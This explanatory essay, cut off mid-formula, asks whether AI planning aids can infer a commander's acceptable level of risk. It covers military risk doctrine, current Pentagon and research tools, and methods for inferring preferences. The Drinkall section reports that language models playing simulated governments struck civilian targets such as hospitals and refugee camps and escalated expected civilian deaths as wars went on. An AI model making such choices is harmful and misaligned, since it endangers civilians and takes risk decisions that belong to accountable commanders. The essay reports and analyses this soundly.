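# Can an AI planning aid infer a commander's acceptable level of risk?

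## What is a commander's acceptable level of risk, and who sets it?

A commander's acceptable level of risk is the limit on possible loss that the commander sets for an operation or one phase of it. Staff officers prepare plans that stay within the limit, and the commander chooses among them and is responsible for the result. An AI planning aid, which is software that drafts, compares or scores plans for a commander and staff, needs this limit as much as a human planner does. The commander can state it, or the software might infer it from planners' past choices.

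The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Operational Risk Management in Integrated Air Defense Systems and Operational Cyber*, a lesson for cadets, illustrates the decisions involved. Planners have to get a B-21 bomber past a network of radars and missile sites with limited jamming. Without jamming, one early-warning radar would detect the bomber for about 63 minutes and another radar, Big Bird, for about 51. Two missile sites would detect it for roughly six minutes and under two. The instructors advise dealing with the missile sites first, rather than the radar with the longest view, because the sites can shoot the bomber down. Once the staff has dealt with them and with the worst of the early-warning radars, it has no jamming left for Big Bird, which still detects the bomber for some 50 minutes. Whether the bomber should fly anyway depends on how much loss the commander will tolerate for this target,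 which more radar data will not settle.

Suppose a planning aid holds the records of a few hundred earlier missions. A user could ask it to predict whether this commander will send the bomber. A prediction is the easiest thing to test, because the user can later compare it with the commander's decision.

A commander's risk tolerance is their actual willingness to accept possible losses for a given gain, whether or not anyone has stated it. Inferring it is harder than predicting the commander's decisions, and good predictions do not guarantee that a system has inferred it correctly. *A Modern Acceptable Level of Risk Model for the Operational Maritime Commander* (Seymour, 2021) notes that an air commander who sets the limit at "low" may mean that the target is not worth the people and aircraft or, more likely in Seymour's view, that later operations need them intact. A system that has learned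 "low" from such a commander's record will predict well on either reading until a much more valuable target turns up. A commander with the first reason would then take more risk, but one with the second might not, and the system has no basis for telling which reason applies.

An estimate of the risk a commander would tolerate, however accurate, does not replace the commander's decision to accept that risk. If the staff plans on the estimate without asking the commander, someone without the authority to accept the risk has in effect accepted it.

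### From mission to orders

The commander has authority over a force and is responsible for what happens to it. Staff planners, who usually each work in one field such as intelligence or logistics, prepare options and assessments but cannot accept risk on the commander's behalf. In a U.S. Army headquarters, the commander and staff work together through the seven steps of the military decision-making process. After the headquarters receives a mission, the staff analyses it, develops several alternative plans called courses of action, plays each one out against likely enemy responses, and compares the results. The commander approves one plan, often with changes, and the staff turns it into orders.

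Risk guidance belongs near the start of planning. After the staff analyses the mission, the commander issues planning guidance and the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. A staff that knows the risk limit by then can drop a plan that exceeds it before working out the details. Under the U.S. Army's *Risk Management* (2021), planners assign risk levels during mission analysis, while developing and war-gaming courses of action, and again while writing the orders. A commander with the right authority accepts the risk when approving the mission.

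To score each hazard, such as a likely ambush site on a convoy route, the planner estimates how probable a harmful event is and how severe its consequences would be, then reads the risk level off a grid.

| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
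| Moderate | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The grid is coarse, especially for combat. Either a single death or complete mission failure counts as catastrophic, so a plan that might kill one soldier can fall in the same cell as one that might kill a battalion. The probability grades are also loosely defined. "Frequent" corresponds to one harmful event in about 500 exposures to the hazard and "likely" to one in about 1,000, while the other three grades have only verbal descriptions.

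After the first scoring, planners propose controls, the Army's word for actions that remove a hazard or reduce its risk, such as an armed escort for the convoy. They then score the hazard again to find the residual risk, which the commander uses to decide. No formula combines the hazards into an overall level. That level must be at least as high as the worst single hazard's, but a commander may rate a mission medium even when every hazard rates low, because small dangers can combine. For this judgement, the Army ranks experience and technical competence above "any set of alphanumeric codes".

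A grid of this sort measures how risky a plan is, not whether it is too risky. The two are easy to confuse because they share a vocabulary. A "high" rating on the grid means that the plan is dangerous, while a "high" acceptable level of risk means that the commander will tolerate a dangerous plan. Software that reads old planning documents has to distinguish the two senses.

For deliberate planning, the Army wants all of this recorded on a standard worksheet, DD Form 2977, and it asks units to keep the completed forms with their after-action reviews. These files are the obvious data source for a system that learns from past decisions. But there are fewer written records once fighting starts, when soldiers may have time only for a quick mental or verbal assessment.

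### Risk to mission, to the force and to civilians

U.S. joint doctrine, which covers all the services, sorts military risk by the kind of loss. Risk to mission is the chance and consequences of failing to achieve the objective, and risk to force is the chance and consequences of losing one's own people and equipment. The U.S. Army advises staffs, in an article on its website, to describe each risk as one or the other and to rate both from low to extremely high.

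Risk to civilians, meaning the chance of harming people who take no part in the fighting and how serious that harm would be, is not a separate category in that division. The Army handles it under "civil considerations", where planners look for hazards that a task poses to the people of the area. It is scored on the severity scale, where unacceptable collateral damage counts as catastrophic and significant collateral damage as critical. A planning aid that tracked only the two joint categories would have to count civilian deaths as a kind of mission failure or leave them out.

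Seymour gives an example of how reducing one of these risks can increase another. Tanker aircraft refuel fighters in the air and cannot defend themselves, so the Air Force normally operates them at a low acceptable level of risk, well away from enemy missiles. Sometimes that is so far back that the fighters have to turn for home before they finish the job. The commander can raise the tanker's acceptable level of risk to moderate and bring it forward, which lowers the risk to mission but raises the risk of losing the tanker and its crew. If the commander instead bombs the missile sites that threaten the tanker, and those sites are in a town, much of the danger shifts to the town's residents.

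Keeping risk to mission low in every engagement can raise the risk that the whole campaign fails. *Simplifying the Risk Equation* (Smith, 2021), a student paper at the U.S. Naval War College, considers a commander who tells every subordinate to keep risk to mission low. Each subordinate wins the local engagement but loses ships, until the fleet is too weak to go on and the campaign fails. A choice can therefore look cautious at one level of command and reckless at the next one up, so a record of the choice is of little use to a planning aid unless it notes the level at which someone made it.

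The Strategy Bridge's *Risk Hindered Decision Making* sharply criticizes the joint risk manual and rejects its division between "risk to mission" and "risk to force", calling them legacy terms or fallacies with no purpose in strategic competition between states. But that criticism concerns long-term strategy. A commander deciding where to put a tanker still has to trade one of these risks against the other.

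### Two scales with numbers

Instructors at the Air Force Academy teach three levels of acceptable risk for aircraft flying to a target. At low risk, the commander accepts no aircraft losses, planners must degrade the enemy's SA-5 missile systems, and the aircraft do not continue if an unexpected threat appears. At medium risk, the commander accepts up to a 10% probability of aircraft loss, and the rule about unexpected threats still applies. At high risk, the limit is 50% and that rule no longer applies. The Academy uses a separate scale for detection because a commander may be willing to let the enemy see a large, well-protected strike force but unwilling to lose any of its aircraft.

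This is teaching material, so its figures are not evidence of what a commander would set in a war, but it shows that a percentage can be ambiguous. Ten per cent could be the chance of losing at least one aircraft, or each aircraft's chance of being lost. If ten aircraft fly and each faces an independent 10% risk, the chance of losing at least one is about 65%. The number of missions also matters, because a crew that accepts a 10% risk on every mission has slightly less than an even chance of surviving seven. A staff officer would probably ask the commander which meaning applied, but a system that infers the limit from past choices has to guess both the percentage and what it refers to.

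For warships, Smith proposes measuring risk as a rate of loss over time. Smith considers a force of one guided-missile cruiser and three destroyers, and treats it as ineffective once two of the four ships are out of action.

| Acceptable level of risk | Expected loss | How long the force lasts | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Normal peacetime attrition | Indefinitely | Freedom of navigation patrols |
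| Moderate | One ship per 30 days | About 60 days | Japan in the Russo-Japanese War |
| Significant | One ship per 48 hours | About 96 hours | U.S. fleet at the Philippine Sea |
| High | One ship per 12 hours | About 24 hours | U.S. fleet at Midway |
| Extreme | Two ships in the first salvo | Ineffective after the first salvo | U.S. force off Samar, 1944 |

Smith estimated the loss rates from historical data and calls for a professional analysis to refine them. The rates are averages for a campaign, so losses in a single battle can be higher without breaking the limit. Going from moderate to significant multiplies the loss rate by fifteen, while the next step multiplies it by four. A system that treated the levels as equally spaced points from one to five would therefore badly misjudge the additional losses a commander accepts in moving from the second to the third.

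Smith's table is based on an official scale. A 2020 U.S. Air Force planning manual has the same five levels, from low to extreme. The air component commander, who directs all the air forces in a joint operation, sets the level. For each level, Seymour describes how confident planners must be about the enemy's location, how they may deal with threats, and which past campaigns to compare losses against. Moderate risk suits a long campaign in which aircraft losses are improbable, such as most of Desert Storm, the 1991 air war against Iraq. At the significant level, the commander will accept substantial losses, provided fresh forces arrive before the unit is used up.

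The limit in this scheme is a ceiling, and Smith thinks it better to operate below it where forces and tactics allow, so a cautious plan may be weak evidence of how much risk the commander would have accepted. One operation can also have several limits at once. In Smith's worked example, a fictional Operation Blue Sword, the commander limits the aircraft carrier to moderate risk because later phases need it, but accepts significant risk to the escorting warships because there are more of them in reserve. The limit can also change between phases, so a planner asked for "the commander's risk tolerance" would need to know which ships and which phase the question covers.

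### Who may accept the risk that remains

The U.S. Army defines risk tolerance as the level of risk the responsible commander is willing to accept, and it has that commander determine it. Here, "risk tolerance" means the willingness itself and "acceptable level of risk" means the limit the commander announces, because the two can differ. Higher headquarters must pass the tolerance down to the subordinates who make risk decisions, although guidance can be vague in practice.

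Suppose a battalion has set a company commander's risk limit at medium, but the planned convoy route rates high even with every escort the company can spare. The company commander is not allowed to accept that risk and has to send the decision up to the battalion. The officer who decides there should have both the authority to take the risk and the resources to reduce it. A battalion commander may have a helicopter to offer, for example, so sending the decision up can change the plan as well as who approves it.

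The rank required to accept a given level of risk varies by command. Commanders publish a policy that sets the approval authority, based on a command risk policy, an Army or local regulation, or another source. The Army refers its officers to its safety regulation, *The Army Safety and Occupational Health Program*, for further guidance. A planning aid doesn't need to infer these limits from past decisions, because a clerk could enter the current policy in an afternoon. The aid could then flag every plan whose residual risk exceeds what its user may accept.

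Joint doctrine gives all the services a common method for assessing risk, but it doesn't set a limit for a given battle. NDU Press (2023) describes the current version, from 2021, as "not a tactical one-size-fits-all approach to risk". The doctrine is meant to make risk assessments consistent across the Department of Defense and easier to communicate.

Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), the commander's risk attitude likewise determines the acceptable level of risk and guides the headquarters staff. NATO warns that an attitude too timid or too bold can ruin an operation. It also calls for defining the levels of likelihood and impact in advance, so that everyone in the organisation uses them the same way.

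An allied commander has limited freedom to set the acceptable level of risk, because each member nation decides how its own personnel are employed, normally by its own standard of acceptable risk. A plan can fall within the NATO commander's limit and still fail because one government will not accept the risk to its troops. NATO adds that attitudes to risk change during an operation. The appetite for risk may be greatest in the opening phase and shrink as the end approaches, with political considerations mattering more over time. A commander's decisions in the first month would then be a poor guide to the risk the same commander would accept in the last.

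### Risk limits, rules of engagement and the law

A risk limit is a point on a scale, so a plan can be closer to it or further from it. The commander who set the limit can change it if the target becomes more valuable or reinforcements arrive.

Rules of engagement work differently from a commander's acceptable level of risk. They are orders from a competent authority that set when, where, how and against whom troops may use force. One rule might forbid firing on a vehicle that has shown no hostile intent, and another might allow strikes near a hospital only with a named general's approval. A plan either complies with a rule or breaks it, and a low expected loss does not make up for a breach. Officers down the chain can usually add restrictions, but they have to ask higher authority to loosen the rules. NATO keeps its rules of engagement in a Military Committee document separate from its risk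 doctrine.

The law of armed conflict sets the outer limit on the risk a commander may accept. No commander can waive it, and the U.S. Army's manual gives it precedence wherever doctrine differs from it. For risk to civilians, the central rule is proportionality, which prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test is what the commander could reasonably foresee when making the decision, regardless of the attack's actual outcome.

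Suppose the B-21's target is a command post under an apartment block. On the Academy's scale, a high acceptable level of risk would let the staff plan for up to an even chance of losing the bomber. The rules of engagement might still require a higher headquarters to approve any strike on a building with residents in it. If the expected deaths among those residents would be excessive compared with what the strike would achieve, the attack is unlawful, regardless of who approved it or how much risk to the bomber the commander would accept. Those who plan the attack also have legal duties here.

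## How do current AI planning aids handle risk?

A commander's risk limit can enter a planning aid in several ways. A staff planner can type it in as guidance, such as an instruction to keep a bomber's chance of loss below 10%. Programmers can make it a fixed threshold, so that the software discards every plan above 10% before anyone sees it. They can instead have the software rank plans by a score that weighs expected losses against the chance of success. Losses can also count against a plan in a reward function, the score that a system learns to maximise or that its developers use to grade its plans.

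An aid with none of these will still produce plans, and each plan will carry some level of risk. That default level comes from the software's training data, its scoring and the wording of its instructions, and it's possible that nobody chose it. For most of the systems the U.S. military uses or is testing, public sources do not show whether or where a commander's risk limit enters the planning.

### Tools at U.S. headquarters

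Thunderforge is a Pentagon project that uses language models to help write war plans. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outreach office in Silicon Valley, chose Scale AI to lead it, with software from Anduril and Microsoft. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025), the system was meant to automate staff work, help draft plans and run wargames of alternative courses of action, starting at the headquarters for the Indo-Pacific and for Europe.

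By May 2025 the Indo-Pacific headquarters was using a language model to assess courses of action, one of its directors, Bob Stephenson, told Defense One (*INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, 2025). The article describes the idea as using a language model "to analyze past behavior" but doesn't say whose behaviour. The analysis would bear on a commander's risk tolerance if it covered the decisions of the command's own planners.

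Thunderforge also uses agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, a repost from the magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes agents that critique a plan across different military domains and flag weaknesses that human planners neglected. These agents need a standard for how much danger to flag. One commander might urgently want to know about a 3% chance of losing a tanker aircraft, while another might find the warning distracting. The public accounts of Thunderforge do not describe the standard or name who sets it. The programme's lead, Bryce Goodman, worries about more basic errors, such as a model writing a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. Staff have to catch errors like that before any risk estimate for the plan is useful.

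The best-known figure about Thunderforge is a 36% reduction in planning time. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for an e-book, applies the figure to "strategic and operational planning time" and cites no study. *Media Monitor* (2026), an aggregator's summary of a Breaking Defense item, applies it only to mission analysis, one of the seven steps in the Army's planning process. It attributes the test to an unnamed "leading defense research organization" and adds that the output was at least as good as that of control groups. The test has not been published, so the 36% is still a vendor's claim, and Scale AI has a large commercial interest in it. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reported the company's latest Pentagon contract in May.

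Even if the 36% figure is right, it measures time and not risk, since a staff could finish sooner with a more dangerous plan. The e-book's examples of "operational risks" are automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily), model drift and manipulation by an adversary. These are dangers of using the software, whereas a commander's acceptable level of risk concerns the danger in the plan.

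In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is aimed more directly at targeting. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. AI.mil, the Pentagon AI office's website, describes a wider scope for the project, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

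The release lists "the reduction of collateral risk" among the project's priorities, but it gives no threshold and does not explain where a commander would enter one. If the agents find forty possible strikes and show the commander five, whatever rule removed the other thirty-five has already applied some standard of risk before the commander chooses. Such rules may also be hard to check across the department. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, an intelligence security official outside the programme expected that governing all the department's agents would be nearly impossible.

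Agent Network builds on work by Palantir, whose Maven Smart System gives commanders a digital map of operations and helps them find and process targets. The U.S. military had Maven in every regional command by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, recall an Army demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. A team of 20 has far fewer people who could question a risky target, and more of the sifting probably happens inside the software, so the software's default standard matters more.

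Most military AI does not write plans. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* finds that current systems are mostly narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. One example is the tool that Air Force special operations crews used in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Lieutenant General Michael Conley told a Senate committee in May that people would normally need 20 to 30 minutes to get top-secret threat intelligence to a crew. With the tool, AI "bots" converted the data to a lower classification and put it in the cockpit within two or three seconds. Conley said that the command had data indicating that this had "saved a lot of aircraft", but he gave no number in the testimony quoted by Seck (2026), in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*.

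That account doesn't mention a risk limit, and the tool may not need one. It warns a crew about a missile site, while the crew and its commanders decide how close to fly. But faster warnings change which routes a limit permits. If the tool cuts the chance of losing a drone on a route from 16% to 8%, a commander with a 10% limit can now approve the route without raising that limit. Anyone comparing the commander's decisions before and after the tool arrived would have to allow for that.

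### Two published designs

Researchers have published more about their prototypes than the Pentagon has about its fielded tools. COA-GPT, a prototype from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, uses a language model to write courses of action (COAs) from a description of the mission, the terrain and the forces on each side. The model's instructions, which Goecks and Waytowich (2024) printed in *COA-GPT*, require it to explain why each plan is acceptable, defined as "the COA must balance cost and risk with advantage gained". They do not specify how much loss is too much, so the model decides that itself.

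A user can then type corrections, and a commander could use these to state a limit, but the experiment did not test this. The researchers used two fixed rounds of feedback, neither of which mentioned losses. One told the aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation, and the other divided the remaining units between a bridge and the enemy's artillery.

The researchers graded the plans by running them in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, in which 16 friendly units cross a river and fight 17 enemy units. A plan earns 10 points for each enemy unit it neutralises and for each friendly unit that advances over a bridge. It loses 10 points for each friendly unit destroyed and for each retreat over a bridge. These weights imply a tolerance for loss, whether or not anyone intended one. Destroying ten enemy units and losing nine friendly ones earns the same net ten points as destroying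 one enemy unit and losing none. A reconnaissance unit counts as much as an armoured one, and the score doesn't account for civilians.

Goecks and Waytowich also compared the plans with the results of one human expert, who ran the scenario 15 times. Each version of COA-GPT wrote five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times. The best version's average score was 3.4% below the expert's. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the expert or any of the earlier AI systems in the comparison. The expert lost the fewest friendly units and destroyed the most enemy units. A staff that looked only at the total score would have missed most of that difference.

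Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT's extra losses probably occurred because it gave each unit one order at the start of the battle, while the expert and the other AI systems could adjust throughout. The losses therefore do not prove that the language model tends to produce riskier plans, and an officer limited to one order per unit might have lost just as many. Troops would face the higher losses whatever the cause, but anyone trying to reduce them needs to know it, because telling the model to be more cautious may do little if the problem is that nobody can change the orders.

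The Army was still testing the system in July 2026, in a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) reports that soldiers can now direct the software by drawing on a shared map. Its programme manager, Amar Marathe, said that communicating intent clearly to machines is a major scientific hurdle. A map sketch works well for showing a route or an objective, but it is harder to see how it could express a commander's acceptable risk, such as a willingness to lose two vehicles but not five.

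In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a South Korean design that would rank plans by weighing several criteria. Software would simulate each friendly plan against the most likely enemy plan, then compare the results on probability of success, estimated damage and the plan's reliability. The design calls for considering these criteria "comprehensively" but does not assign them weights or include a commander's limit on acceptable risk.

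The weights can determine which plan the software recommends. Suppose plan A has an 80% chance of success and would lose 30% of the force, while plan B has a 65% chance and would lose 10%. If the software subtracts the percentage lost from the chance of success, A scores 50 and B scores 55, so it recommends B. If it counts losses at half weight, A scores 65 and B scores 60, so it recommends A. A planner who saw only the recommendation would not know that it depended on the weight set for losses.

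Weighting losses is also different from limiting them. A commander who will not accept losses above 20% has ruled out plan A under either weighting. But a plan with a 99% chance of success and 60% losses would score 69 with damage at half weight, beating both A and B. Software can combine the two methods by removing every plan above the commander's limit, then ranking the rest, but someone has to supply the limit.

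In the South Korean design, Park and colleagues want the simulation to use models trained on doctrine, historical combat data, and plans that experts judged optimal in tactical discussions. The losses those experts thought acceptable would then shape the recommendations, even if the training data contained no mention of risk tolerance. The paper describes an architecture and reports no trial of it, so there is no evidence yet of how cautious its plans would be. Park and colleagues also want the system to explain its recommendations to the commander, who makes the final decision.

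### A chatbot in the commander's place

Major Mike Eads, then executive officer of the U.S. Army's 2nd Cavalry Regiment, made a chatbot to stand in for his commander, Colonel Donald Neal, whose call sign was Dragoon 6. In *My Commander Is Available 24/7*, Eads (2025) describes using ChatGPT to create this persona, "D6.1", to give the staff Neal's guidance when Neal was busy.

Most of the material came from Eads, who answered ChatGPT's questions about the colonel for about eight hours over several sessions. He added formal documents on Neal's command philosophy, approach to mentoring, expectations of the staff and standards for staff work. One included Neal's result on the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into sixteen personality types. Eads then refined the persona by trying it on real staff work.

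Eads does not list any of Neal's past risk decisions among the inputs, or mention asking Neal how many casualties or vehicles he would accept losing for an objective. Neal's personality type, ISFJ, came with advice on communication and working relationships, which gives little basis for estimating an acceptable loss rate for a river crossing. The persona may well have reflected how Neal liked to be briefed, but its only sources on risk were Eads's impressions, anything relevant in Neal's written guidance, and the language model's general tendencies.

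The regiment nevertheless used D6.1 at the planning stage where a risk limit should be set. During a command post exercise, which trains a headquarters without deploying its combat units, the chatbot wrote a problem statement, a mission statement, planning guidance and the criteria for comparing courses of action. It produced the criteria in under 30 seconds. If those criteria gave speed more weight than protecting the force, the staff would have used them to compare courses of action before the colonel saw any of the plans.

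Eads judged the outputs effective and doctrinally sound, and he credits the exercise with cutting planning cycles nearly in half. But the staff had also stopped using slides, moved to Maven and started working in parallel, so the chatbot's share of the gain is unknown. He reports no test in which D6.1 and Neal answered the same questions separately. The staff could easily run one by giving both twenty plans with different expected losses and comparing which ones each rejected. Eads warns against relying on the tool without checking its output. He proposes giving a future version the commander's risk tolerance and the unit's earlier decision matrices, which suggests that he did not consider the question of risk settled.

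### What language models choose by default

When nobody has supplied a risk limit, the language model's own tendencies matter. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, measured these tendencies by having models simulate an air war. Each simulation had six fictional nations, all run by the same model, over 14 turns. On each turn a nation could choose up to three actions from a menu of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five of the strikes hit military targets, five hit purely civilian ones, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five hit "dual-use" targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, divided equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. The inputs he lists for each nation are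 profiles of all the players and a summary of recent events. They do not include a casualty ceiling.

Drinkall estimated harm by giving each strike on a civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on the average of three real attacks from the past decade. A strike on a bridge counts as 5 deaths, on a railway station as 30 and on a hospital as 210.

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
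|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any strike on a civilian target | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

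Deliberately attacking a civilian target violates the principle of distinction, the legal rule that forces may attack only military objectives. Every model did this at least sometimes. These strikes were a small share of the models' actions, since six nations with up to three actions in each of 14 turns could take 252 per simulation, but a single strike on a refugee camp makes a plan unlawful. The number of civilian strikes differed by a statistically reliable amount only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. The models differed little on dual-use targets.

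All three models chose more harmful strikes as the war went on. Across the models, expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A staff that tested a planning aid only on a scenario's opening move would miss this increase.

These figures do not predict how a fielded planning aid would behave. Half the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and the models played national governments rather than staff planners. All the players were models, so the study cannot show whether officers would have done better. The three models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and the military may adapt the ones it uses. Park and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by K. Payne in which frontier models played opposing leaders in nuclear crises, but their summary covers strategic reasoning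 and escalation, so it does not update Drinkall's figures for civilian harm. The finding that different models can accept quite different amounts of harm in the same scenario probably carries over to newer models.

Drinkall also describes fixed thresholds that U.S. forces have used. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike with an expected 30 civilian deaths needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, and in Afghanistan in 2008 the figure was reportedly 35. A planning aid could easily apply such a rule, provided it checked each strike separately. In Drinkall's simulations, every civilian target on the menu counts as at least 64 deaths, yet the late-war average of 27.7 falls below both thresholds because many strikes on bridges and power stations pulled it down. The thresholds determine only who must approve a strike, not whether it is lawful.

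Drinkall concludes that a military choosing a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to take on. A headquarters could measure that risk before relying on a planning aid. It could run the aid many times on the same scenarios, first without a stated risk limit and then with one, and record the expected losses and civilian deaths in the resulting plans. If the plans barely changed, typing in the commander's guidance had little effect. The headquarters would have to repeat the test after every change of model, because a new model could produce riskier plans from identical guidance. Such changes may be easy to make in COA-GPT, which the Army designed so that researchers can swap its components without rebuilding the system.

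## Can risk tolerance be worked out from past decisions in principle?

To test whether a planning aid keeps to a commander's risk limit, a headquarters first has to know the limit. If nobody has written it down, the headquarters could try to infer it from the missions the commander approved and refused. Economists and computer scientists have studied this kind of inference for decades, mostly on civilians such as car buyers and taxi drivers. They start with a record of the options a person had and the ones they took, and a model of how risk tolerance affects choices. They then search for the tolerance that makes the recorded choices most probable.

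To infer a commander's risk limit from past decisions, an analyst has to assume a model of how the commander chooses, because the record does not contain one. Two analysts who assume different models can get very different limits from the same decisions.

### From a record to a limit

Suppose a commander has to decide whether to send one bomber against one target. Destroying the target is worth *g*, losing the bomber costs *ℓ*, and the chance of losing it is *p*. To keep the sums short, assume that the bomber either destroys the target and comes home or the enemy shoots it down first. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of risky choice in economics, the commander gives each outcome a utility *u*, weights it by its probability and adds up the results:

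$$EU(\text{fly}) = (1-p)\,u(g) + p\,u(-\ell), \qquad u(x) = \frac{1-e^{-\lambda x}}{\lambda}$$

Keeping the bomber at home has a utility of zero, so the commander sends it if the sum is positive. The parameter λ measures risk aversion. As λ approaches zero, *u(x)* becomes *x* and the commander is risk-neutral, caring only about the average result. A higher λ gives large losses more weight relative to their size. If the bomber is worth four times as much as the target, a risk-neutral commander accepts up to a 20% chance of losing the bomber. With λ at 0.25 the limit is about 11.4%, and with λ at 0.5 it is about 5.8%.

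Real people are less consistent than this, so analysts usually add a noisy choice rule:

$$P(\text{fly}) = \frac{e^{EU(\text{fly})/\sigma}}{e^{EU(\text{fly})/\sigma} + e^{EU(\text{hold})/\sigma}}$$

When σ is close to zero, the commander almost always picks the better option, and when it is very large, the choice is close to a coin toss. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys work in economics and machine learning and shows that both fields arrived at this formula. Economists usually attribute the noise to things the person knew and the analyst did not, such as a tired crew, while machine-learning researchers treat it as randomness in the choice itself.

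The analyst then multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded decisions to get the likelihood, and looks for the parameters that make it highest. Take an invented record of five missions. The commander approved three with staff-estimated loss probabilities of 2%, 5% and 8%, and refused two at 15% and 20%. Expected utility falls in a straight line as *p* rises, so the choice rule can be written in terms of the limit τ at which the commander is undecided:

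$$P(\text{approve}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(p-\tau)/\sigma}}$$

With σ set at two percentage points, a limit of 11.7% has the highest likelihood, 0.68. Limits of 6% and 18% look doubtful, with likelihoods of 0.15 and 0.13. But a limit of 9% has a likelihood of 0.50, close enough to the highest that five decisions are too few to rule it out.

Even the peak at 11.7% depends on the assumed noise. If the analyst also estimates σ from the data, the estimate shrinks towards zero, because the commander never approved a mission riskier than one they refused. Every limit between 8% and 15% then fits all five decisions perfectly, so the decisions can't narrow the range further. If the bomber is worth four targets, this range corresponds to a λ between about 0.13 and 0.39.

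The reason for the limit is harder to infer from the record. A risk-neutral commander who values the bomber at 7.8 targets has the same 11.4% limit as a risk-averse commander with a λ of 0.25 who values it at four targets. Their limits differ when the stakes grow. Suppose two bombers fly together against two targets, and either both succeed or the enemy shoots both down. The risk-neutral commander's limit stays at 11.4%, while the risk-averse commander's drops to 5.8%.

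### Four explanations of the same five decisions

The range of 8% to 15% is right only if the commander believed the staff's estimates, considered the targets equally valuable and was free to approve every mission.

| What lay behind the decisions | Commander's limit |
|---|---|
| The commander took the staff's estimates at face value | Between 8% and 15% |
| The commander privately halved the staff's estimates | Between 4% and 7.5% |
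| Tolerance rises with target value, and the refused targets were worth half as much | Between 8% and 30% for a full-value target |
| A legal or political ban forced both refusals | At least 8%, with no upper bound |

Suppose a commander approved missions with estimated risks of 2%, 5% and 8% and refused missions at 15% and 20%. If the commander halves the estimates, they think they approved missions at 1%, 2.5% and 4% and refused them at 7.5% and 10%. If tolerance is proportional to the target's value, refusing a half-value target at 15% shows only that the limit for a full-value target is below 30%. And if a ban ruled out the two refused missions, the refusals are no evidence of the commander's limit, which could be 9% or 40%.

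More decisions of the same sort would narrow the range for the commander's limit under each explanation, but they would not settle which explanation is correct. A thousand more might put the limit between 11% and 11.5% if the commander accepts the staff's estimates, or between 5.5% and 5.75% if the commander halves them.

While conditions stay the same, a planning aid can predict well using the wrong explanation, so even a year of accurate predictions wouldn't reveal the mistake. The aid will correctly predict approval for a full-value target at 6% and refusal for another mission like the refused ones. But suppose the commander halved the estimates because the staff had been overrating the enemy's missiles. Better intelligence corrects the error, so the staff now put a mission at 10% that they would have put at 20%, and the commander stops halving their estimates. The aid, with its limit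 of 11.7%, predicts approval, but the commander, whose real limit is below 7.5%, refuses the mission as before.

Travel researchers have the same difficulty. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring what travellers want, warns that preferences estimated with incomplete information can also reflect people's beliefs and constraints. A driver who never takes a certain bridge may dislike it, wrongly believe it is always jammed, or drive a lorry that is too heavy for it.

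### Decisions that affect later ones

This section has so far treated each mission separately, but in a campaign a bomber lost on Monday can't fly on Thursday. A commander may therefore refuse a mission to save aircraft for later ones, rather than out of any dislike of risk. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is a family of methods for such sequences of decisions. These methods start with observed behaviour and look for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that scores highest on a given reward function.

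The value of taking action *a* in situation *s* is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever situation comes next:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

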